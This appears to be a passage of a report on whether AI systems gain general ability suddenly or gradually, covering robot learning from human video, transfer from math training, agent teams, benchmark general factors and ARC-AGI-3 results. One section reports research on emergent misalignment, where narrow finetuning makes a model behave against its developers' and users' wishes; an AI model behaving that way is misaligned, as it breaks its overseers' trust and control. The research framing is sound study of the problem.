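This study comes closest to the claim of a sudden transition. The researchers repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training covered different shares of the available scenes and tasks. Human video did not help models trained on none or a quarter of this variety. It helped substantially at three quarters or more, and most when the earlier training also included other types of robot. Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer emerges past a critical threshold of diversity. But they compared only six levels of training, and a gain that grows steadily from near zero could look much the same. The amount of robot data may also have grown with its variety.

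The model could now learn from a wider range of demonstrations, but the robots were not working out new tasks for themselves, because the human videos showed what to do. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a related effect with a model that predicts video as well as movements. Adding videos of another robot, without any record of that robot's commands, raised average progress on unseen tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%.

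Training robot models on more human video seems to improve them gradually. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and used between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for one that also predicted video. These gains amount to only 13 and 14 more successes in 240 attempts, and either could be due to chance. The clearer result is that errors in predicting wrist position fell steadily, while errors for wrist rotation and finger movements did not consistently improve. The models apparently learned more from human video about where to move a hand than about how to use it.

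*EgoScale* (2026) reports more encouraging results for fingers, with consistent gains on robots with dexterous hands. It used far more video, over 20,000 hours, and added a stage of training on matched human and robot data, according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026). Prediction error fell by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in video, with no sign of a threshold. This doesn't contradict Kareer and colleagues, because their threshold was in the diversity of the robot data.

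### Training a language model only on mathematics

Reinforcement learning on mathematics is narrow training in a different sense, because it starts with a model that already knows a great deal. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 publicly available models with extra training in reasoning. Most that had become good at mathematics did not improve as much in other areas. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in size, design and data.

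For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same math problems in two ways. One version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The other learned to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
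| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly helped with science and programming. It made almost no difference to following instructions and little difference to medical questions. Imitation helped with science and planning but lowered most of the other scores.

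Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the four tests outside mathematics (science, programming, planning and medicine) from 30.2 to 51.0. (The paper prints the second average as 60.0, which does not match its individual scores.) Planning accounts for about two thirds of that rise, and imitation raised the planning score even more than reinforcement learning did. Both kinds of training may have taught the model to reason before answering or to give answers in the expected form. Format could also explain some of the losses, since a score of 2.3 suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers.

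Reinforcement learning also changed the network's internal activity less than imitation did, so its advantage may be partly that the model forgot less, rather than that it learned more about other subjects from mathematics. The imitation version learned from another model's solutions, so the two versions did not receive exactly the same information. The experiment is good evidence that transfer can happen, but it used only one base model and one set of problems, so it is weak evidence about how often transfer happens.

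### Changes in conduct

Narrow finetuning can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations, as Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. This effect is now called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They used the model's internal activity before finetuning to partly predict which answers would be misaligned.

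Such a change can be dangerous, but it is not a gain in ability. A translator who becomes rude to every client behaves differently across many conversations but has not learned another language. To show a gain in ability, researchers would need to find tasks that the model could not do before finetuning, even with a suitable prompt, but can do afterwards. Emergent misalignment still shows that a small amount of narrow training can affect much of what a network does. Useful transfer may rely on the same kind of shared internal mechanisms.

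### Tasks hidden in the training data

Developers who say they did not train a system for a task may mean that the task was not part of the training objective. The training data may still contain examples of it. Predicting the next part of a video is a single objective, but a large collection of videos may include people tracing outlines, solving mazes and standing in front of green screens. A model that learns to continue those clips gets practice at all of these tasks. Such a model may never have been narrow, even though its developers trained it with one objective on one kind of data.

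Searching the training data, as OpenAI did for the contest problems, can find copies of a test question but may miss close variants. Robotics researchers can list the robots in their data, so they can be more confident that a test robot's body is new, though not that its movements are. A system is less likely to have practised invented rules written in random symbols, but such rules tend to be simple and far removed from useful work.

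Breslow and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with the bit strings written as ordinary 0s and 1s instead of random digits, and its scores rose sharply. They attribute the rise to text about manipulating bit strings in its training data. Someone who saw only the higher scores could have greatly overestimated Qwen3's ability to learn unfamiliar rules from examples.

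## Joining many narrow systems into one

Evo2 and the robot models became somewhat broader through training. In another version of the claim, breadth comes from connecting systems that each stay narrow. A chess program, a translator and a route planner would each still do one job, but a large enough collection of such programs, with enough links between them, would start to work as a single system with abilities that none of the programs has.

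### A critical number of connections

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, expressed this idea mathematically in 1987. They predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly "from disjointed parts into coherent structures" once their connectivity passed a critical value. They were describing the AI of the time, such as networks of linked concepts and programs made of many if-then rules.

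The model follows the effects of a single event. Suppose each process in the system sets off z others on average. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) explains that the average number of processes affected, including the original one, is then 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and unlimited otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as for Turing's atomic pile. In a real system, the effects can spread through only a limited number of levels. If that number is d, counting the original process as the first level, the total is (1 − z^d)/(1 − z), or d when z = 1.

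| Processes set off by each process, z | Total affected, 10 levels | Total affected, 100 levels | Total affected, no limit on levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 | unlimited |

Nothing special happens at z = 1 with 10 levels, but with 100 levels a small increase in z makes an enormous difference. Someone who tested only a small version of a system could therefore miss the change.

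Huberman and Hogg also applied the model to search, where crossing the threshold is harmful. Suppose a program is looking for one path through a tree with b branches at every junction, and a rule of thumb lets it reject each wrong branch with probability 1 − p. In the wrong parts of the tree, an average of z = bp branches survive at each junction. Luu gives the average number of junctions the program examines for each step along the right path as

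(2 − z − p) / (2(1 − z)).

When each junction has ten branches, a program whose rule rejects 95% of wrong branches visits about 1.5 junctions per step. That number rises to about 5 if the rule rejects 91%, and to about 46 if it rejects 90.1%. If the rule rejects 90% or less, the number keeps growing as the tree gets deeper. The transition is real, but it makes the program slower and gives it no new abilities.

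### Spreading activation

Spreading activation is a method for finding the items in a memory that are most closely related to a cue. The memory is a network of concepts. Activating "canary" sends some activity to "bird" and "yellow", which pass some of it on to their own neighbours. Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, used this method to test the prediction in a companion paper in *Science*. At each time step N, the activity of the nodes is

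A(N) = C(N) + (1 − γ)A(N − 1) + αRA(N − 1).

A(N) lists the activity of every node, and C(N) is the input from outside. The relaxation rate γ is the share of its activity that a node loses at each step, and α sets how much activity the node sends to its neighbours. The matrix R divides that amount among the neighbours according to link strength. The parameter μ is the average number of links per node.

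The theory predicts three phases. If α is well below γ, the activity settles down and stays near its source. If α is greater than γ but μ is below 1, the activity keeps growing but cannot leave a small cluster of nodes. If α is greater than γ and μ is above 1, it keeps growing and also spreads through much of the network.

Shrager and colleagues simulated networks of 100 nodes, with one node as a constant source, and averaged the results over 25 trials. They first set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.4 and increased the number of links from 20 to 100, which raises μ from 0.4 to 2. The share of active nodes rose gradually, as they expected in such a small network. But the variation between trials, relative to the average, peaked at around 50 links (μ = 1), the predicted transition point. They then kept the number of links at 20 or 70 and raised α/γ from 0.67 to 1.5. Total activity increased sharply when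 the ratio passed 1.

Only the experiment that varies the number of links tests the effect of joining parts together. The threshold at α = γ would exist even in a network of two linked nodes. R divides activity without changing the total, so each step multiplies the existing total by 1 − γ + α. If the source adds one unit per step, the total settles at 1/(γ − α) when α is below γ and grows without limit otherwise.

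The published averages fit this explanation. The researchers stopped each trial when the total reached 100, yet the average total above the threshold was about 30 with 20 links and 75 with 70 links. In random networks with 0.4 and 1.4 links per node, about 33% and 75% of nodes have at least one link. So activity seems to have grown to the limit whenever the source had a neighbour. Shrager and colleagues also used only one size of network, so they did not show that the transition gets sharper in larger ones.

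They concluded that systems that learn by adding links, as some models of human memory do, might change abruptly as they learn. Most researchers had assumed that such systems would improve smoothly.

### Reaching a part and being useful to it

Activity in these simulations is just a number. Shrager and colleagues measured how far it spread, but not whether the network found the right memory. If a cue activates most of the network, it may even be harder to tell which items are relevant.

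The threshold for connection is also very low. In a random network of 1,000 programs, a giant cluster starts to form at about 500 links, and any ordinary computer network provides far more. A chess program could send its board positions to a translation program, but the translation program could not use them. The receiving program must be able to interpret a message and act on it, and the system needs a way to route messages. Huberman and Hogg's model includes none of this. A link in their model means only that one process can affect another, whereas links in the graph from Lubana and colleagues joined words that belong together, so a chain of links could support a valid inference.

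The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis raised a similar doubt in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988) about the idea that a network of artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think once it reached some critical mass. A builder could not learn from this idea how to construct such a network or why it would work. Hillis called it a "seductive idea" because it would let people build intelligence without understanding it.

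Hillis left room for emergence and told a parable about how it might have produced human intelligence. Apes imitate one another's sounds, and catchy "songs" spread through the group without helping the apes. Later, some songs become associated with particular situations, such as finding food. Apes that can tell the songs apart now have an advantage, so the apes and the songs evolve together. Hillis presented this as a story rather than a theory, but it illustrates the missing step. The apes were connected from the start, but the connection became valuable only when the songs carried information the apes could use.

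### Minsky's agents and Drexler's services

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the engineer Eric Drexler both argued that specialised parts could together produce broad abilities, but neither argued that connecting the parts would be enough. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, called agents, that are not intelligent individually. In one example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires further agents that find it, grasp it and put it in place. The skill depends on which agent calls which, and the same agents linked at random would almost never build a tower. Minsky offered this as a theory of how minds might work, not as an experimental result.

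Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a model called comprehensive AI services. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), he argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating modular services, each limited to certain tasks, than from a single agent. One of these services develops new services, which is how the whole system could learn. If a farmer asked for help with an unfamiliar crop disease, one service might collect photographs, another train a classifier on them, and a third test it. The system could then do something that none of its parts could do before. However, a service that can organise this for any request is not very narrow itself.

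A common objection is that one system that learns everything together may outperform a collection of specialists. It can use what it learns in one area to improve in another, and it doesn't have to compress its knowledge into messages between modules. OpenAI's o3 beat an older model that used a hand-made contest strategy, which is consistent with this objection, although o3 also had more training.

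Drexler's model allows for broad services as well as narrow ones, so if broad training works best, developers can build a broadly trained model and offer it as a service. He was mainly arguing against the assumption that advanced AI must be a single agent pursuing its own goals, and a broadly trained model does not have to be such an agent. This is a reasonable defence of his model, but it means giving up the idea that generality comes from narrow parts.

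Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect specialised models. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. This could explain why specialised models remain in use, but it does not show that a collection of them would be general.

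### Single agents and teams

Developers now build teams of AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly take an action, observe the result and decide what to do next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and type of organisation. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

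The teams were organised in four ways. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and the system combined their answers without checking them against one another. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results. Decentralised teams discussed the problem as equals, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table shows how much higher or lower each type's average score was than a single agent's.

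| Task | Single agent's average score | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
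| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Organising agents into a team made a large difference on particular tasks, but the average change across all tasks and types of team was only −0.3%. The results for fixing software and using a terminal are less certain because each combination had only 20 problems.

Task structure explains much of the contrast. In a merger analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and the effects on operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, although only the crafting job was necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages.

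Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since decentralised teams improved on a single-agent score of 63%. The researchers call this conclusion their most robust finding, but the term that represents the effect in their statistical model was no longer reliable when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The main remaining result, that scores are higher on tasks that single agents do well, is unsurprising.

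If joining agents caused a transition, performance should improve sharply at some team size. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two of Google's models and found that performance rose and then fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The costs of coordination grew faster than the team. By the researchers' fitted formula, the number of turns that n agents take is

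2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. They expect 157 for ten, which is an extrapolation. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents have too little capacity left for reasoning when a team has more than three or four members. Gemini 2.0 Flash's peak at seven suggests that this limit is not universal.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents and rose in larger teams as agents used more of their tokens to coordinate. Some of the initial fall is expected, since more agents were sharing the same work, and total token use kept rising as teams grew. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications.

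These experiments test the claim about narrow parts only indirectly, because every agent was a general-purpose language model that could attempt the whole task alone. The results therefore show how division of labour affects systems that are already broad. Mixing different models did not help much either. In 13 mixed teams on the web task, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only strong models, and the decentralised ones scored 2 points above. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger groups might start to specialise or organise themselves spontaneously, a change they compare with phase transitions in other complex systems.

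### General ability in a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could first appear in such a group. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, agents that each fall short of general intelligence have complementary skills and pass tasks to one another. For a financial report, one agent could search for news and company filings, another could extract the figures, and another could write code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent would assign the work and write the summary. Kim and colleagues' results make this example plausible, since teams helped most with financial analysis. The hypothesis requires teams to do similarly well on almost everything people routinely do, including tasks whose steps depend on one another, and nobody has shown that they can.

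The change could be gradual, as agents slowly accumulate skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better coordinator to decide which agent should do what. The network could also grow quickly if shared communication standards made it very easy to connect a new agent. The ease of connection would then determine the number of links, much like μ in the simulations. But a better coordinator could transform a network without adding any links, so Tomašev and colleagues have a different cause in mind from Huberman and Hogg's. If the coordinator can understand any request and choose the right specialist, much of the network's generality may be in the coordinator itself.

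They argue in part that no single model comes close to the full range of human abilities. For example, they noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The evaluation organisation METR has since estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes about half of tasks that take at least 16 hours. As single models improve, a network of weaker agents becomes less likely to reach general ability first.

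Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They recognise that there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives. They would still count a network that hired human experts for narrow jobs as a weaker form of it, if the network set its own objectives.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses four possible routes from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, which it describes as exceeding the abilities of large human organisations. One route is a large group of agents. Those agents are already general, so this route does not turn narrow systems into a general one.

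Both papers compare groups of agents to research institutes, which can solve problems too broad for any one scientist. The comparison is more convincing for Genewein and colleagues' agents than for narrow ones. A chemist and a statistician can work together because each can learn enough of the other's subject to ask sensible questions, and a chess program cannot do that.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. They write that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the agents are copies of a general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Specialisation could matter more, they think, if a group used the resources it saved to support more agents and new specialities, which might save still more resources.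 They say it is an open question whether a group of similar language models can achieve more than its members in this way.

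## Whether the strongest models have become more general

Developers test each new language model on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. One of the four claims people make about generality is that performance on different tasks improves together, and scores from many models show whether it does. A jump in those scores over time would be evidence that the improvement was sudden.

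### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability, general intelligence, to explain it. A correlation measures the strength of such a link. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. People's scores on a wide range of mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50.

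Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in test scores a single factor could account for. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which gives five tests a total variance of 5. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the such sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

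If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variance. With r = 0.5, this comes to 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for 39. A small set of tests therefore tends to give a higher percentage, so percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable.

### A rise and fall in the general factor

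Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to published scores of models released between 2019 and 2025. He collected 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main tests: MMLU, the GSM8K maths problems, the harder MATH competition problems, the HumanEval programming test, and the GPQA Diamond science questions. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component explained 90% of the variance.

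The effective dimension expresses the same result as a number of independent abilities:

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

Here the sum is 5.03 (it would be exactly 5 without rounding), and the squares add up to 20.39, so d = 25.30/20.39, or about 1.24. For comparison, d would be 5 for five unrelated tests, 2.5 for five tests that all correlate at 0.5, and 1 for five perfectly correlated tests. By this measure, the five benchmarks measure nearly the same thing.

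Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to all the laboratories scaling up similar networks at the time, and the fall to specialisation. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

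The groups are too small to establish this pattern. Two components can always describe the scores of three models exactly, so the first must explain at least half the variance even if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer also shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in 20, and with four models it would do so more often. The 64% in the last period is therefore compatible with a strong general factor or none, and Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

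The fall from the second period to the third has more support. On all five tests, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer concludes that the models' designs had diverged, but a narrower spread of ability would also lower the share. If general ability accounts for 90% of the variance on every test and random error for the rest, any two tests correlate at 0.90 and the first component of five tests explains 92%. If the next group of models differs only half as much in general ability, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the share to 75%, although the tests still measure the same ability. Krakauer notes that scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

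Shared progress over time, by contrast, inflates correlations. Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Likewise, a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on almost any test. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then explained 77% of the variance across the 19 models, down from 90%. This is good evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of progress, though a straight line may not remove the whole trend.

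Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, and the average over all ten was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests have almost equal weights, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation −0.25 if the five remainders vary equally. The positive correlations that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more informative. They suggest that difficult reasoning and routine procedures are partly separate abilities.

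### Larger samples of models

Studies with more models also find a general factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), analysed 591 models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–50% in people. They downloaded all the scores on one day in March 2024, when half the models were less than about five months old, so progress over time affects these results less than it affects Krakauer's.

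However, nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU and used the same four-option format, so a model that could not handle it would do badly on all nine. None of the tests covered spatial ability. Partly for that reason, Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

They also compared scores on the general factor with model size, which might reveal a transition. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. If ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters, a graph with a linear horizontal axis will show most of the rise at the left, so the steep early rise does not indicate a threshold.

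*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Test scores were less closely linked in an earlier study of 29 models, with an average correlation of 0.56 according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

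*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, separates general ability from skills specific to each benchmark, using more than 4,000 publicly available models and six benchmarks. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units on the study's scale. It raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.52, and changed the other five specific factors by no more than 0.13. Larger models therefore did better on most of these tests because of whatever the tests have in common. Training models to follow instructions raised the factor specific to instruction-following by 1.82 and lowered the one specific to a test of reasoning about stories by 1.03.

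Many of these 4,000 models are modified versions of the same few, so they are not independent cases. After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained, only one of the models in the top 1% of the public ranking was still in the top 1% on the general factor. The factor is stable enough to describe the whole group, but a model's place near the top depends heavily on how researchers calculate the ranking.

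### Why the scores rise together

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One passage on Epoch's page swaps the two figures.) The small difference suggests that the general factor reflects more than repeated testing of the same subject. But some of the benchmarks include models from as far back as 2019, and Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

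In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance in a larger set of benchmarks. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

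Epoch describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

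In a deep world, a sudden gain in the shared ability would spread to tasks that nobody had prepared the model for, whereas a model in a contingent world could improve on every benchmark and still fail at a task its developers had overlooked. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved one model at science and programming but hardly at medical questions, which suggests a world between the two.

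### What a general factor leaves out

A strong general factor does not show that any model is broad. The analysis removes the average score on each test and uses only the differences between models. If three models scored 1%, 2% and 3% on every test, one component would explain all the variance, although all three would be nearly useless. Researchers have also found a general factor in dogs and deer. A factor reflects only the tests in the analysis, so a set of written exams provides no information about whether a model can learn a job over several weeks.

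Conversely, the factor can weaken while models become more capable. Suppose one model scores 30% in both mathematics and writing, and another scores 50% in both, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If one successor scores 80% in mathematics and 90% in writing, and the other scores 90% and 80%, the correlation becomes −1, although both new models do better than the old ones on both tests. So even if the fall in Krakauer's data is real, models may have become broader while developing different strengths.

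To assess breadth, researchers need to know what level each model reaches on each ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduces 18 scales for rating the demands of each question. A question might require expert knowledge of chemistry but very little reasoning, for example. A model's results on questions of varying difficulty then give a profile of its abilities. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, these ratings predicted a model's success on individual questions better than several other methods did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

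A narrow system would score high on a few scales and low on the rest. A sudden gain in generality would appear as a rise on most scales between two models of nearly the same size. Fifteen models are too few to locate such a change, but the scales are better suited than a general factor to finding one.

### The trend since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page on GPT-6 Astra.

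The index has risen faster since 2024, but it has not jumped. It rose by an average of about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster than before. This is weak evidence of a phase transition, because more spending or better training methods could also speed up progress, and the index is plotted against time rather than a control variable such as model size.

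An index like this also cannot show whether models have become broader. It is built on the assumption that ability has a single dimension, and a model can gain points by improving greatly on a few benchmarks or slightly on many.

### Learning to play unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn something new. It consists of turn-based computer games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. People with no preparation have solved all the games.

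The score depends on how efficiently the system plays. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 100%. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%.

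The launch scores come from The Decoder, and the next three come from Alberto Romero's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the July score for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September score. The last column shows each score divided by its distance from 100%.

| Model | Score in ARC Prize's standard tests | Score divided by the remaining distance to 100% |
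|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |

This is the fastest rise on any benchmark discussed here, and the benchmark tests the ability that matters most for generality. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game.

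The scoring makes the rise look more abrupt, much as exact scoring does in arithmetic. A model that takes four times as many actions as a human scores 6% on a level, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes the same number scores 100%. ARC Prize also planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions, so a model that needed six times as many would score zero. In the last column of the table, the increase comes in steps of 3.5- to 5.6-fold after GPT-5.5, rather than in a single jump. The change was very fast, but it was spread over several models from two companies, and those models differ in far more than size.

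Developers may also have trained their later models for this kind of game. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, although this does not show that Anthropic trained the model on the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

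### One model, two scores

ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The difference came from the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can still access from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

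Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. With the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the other harness, it scored at least 98.4% at both settings. More thinking can partly make up for lost memory, but it adds little when the model keeps its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score as 38.3% with the new settings, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That is a nearly fivefold increase, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

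François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. In one test, a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the first case came from the people who wrote the harness, so Chollet has good reason to make the distinction.

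By Chollet's rule, 99.9% is the better estimate of what GPT-6 Astra can do with its usual memory features, while 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models. Because the gap between the two scores is not progress over time, comparing the launch scores with 99.9% would exaggerate the speed of the change.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can learn new games of one general type. Each game is short, and the new games share a format with the old ones, as the tasks did in the regression and image experiments. Still, working out unstated rules and goals is a much broader skill than sorting images into ten classes.

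### Different leaders for different tasks

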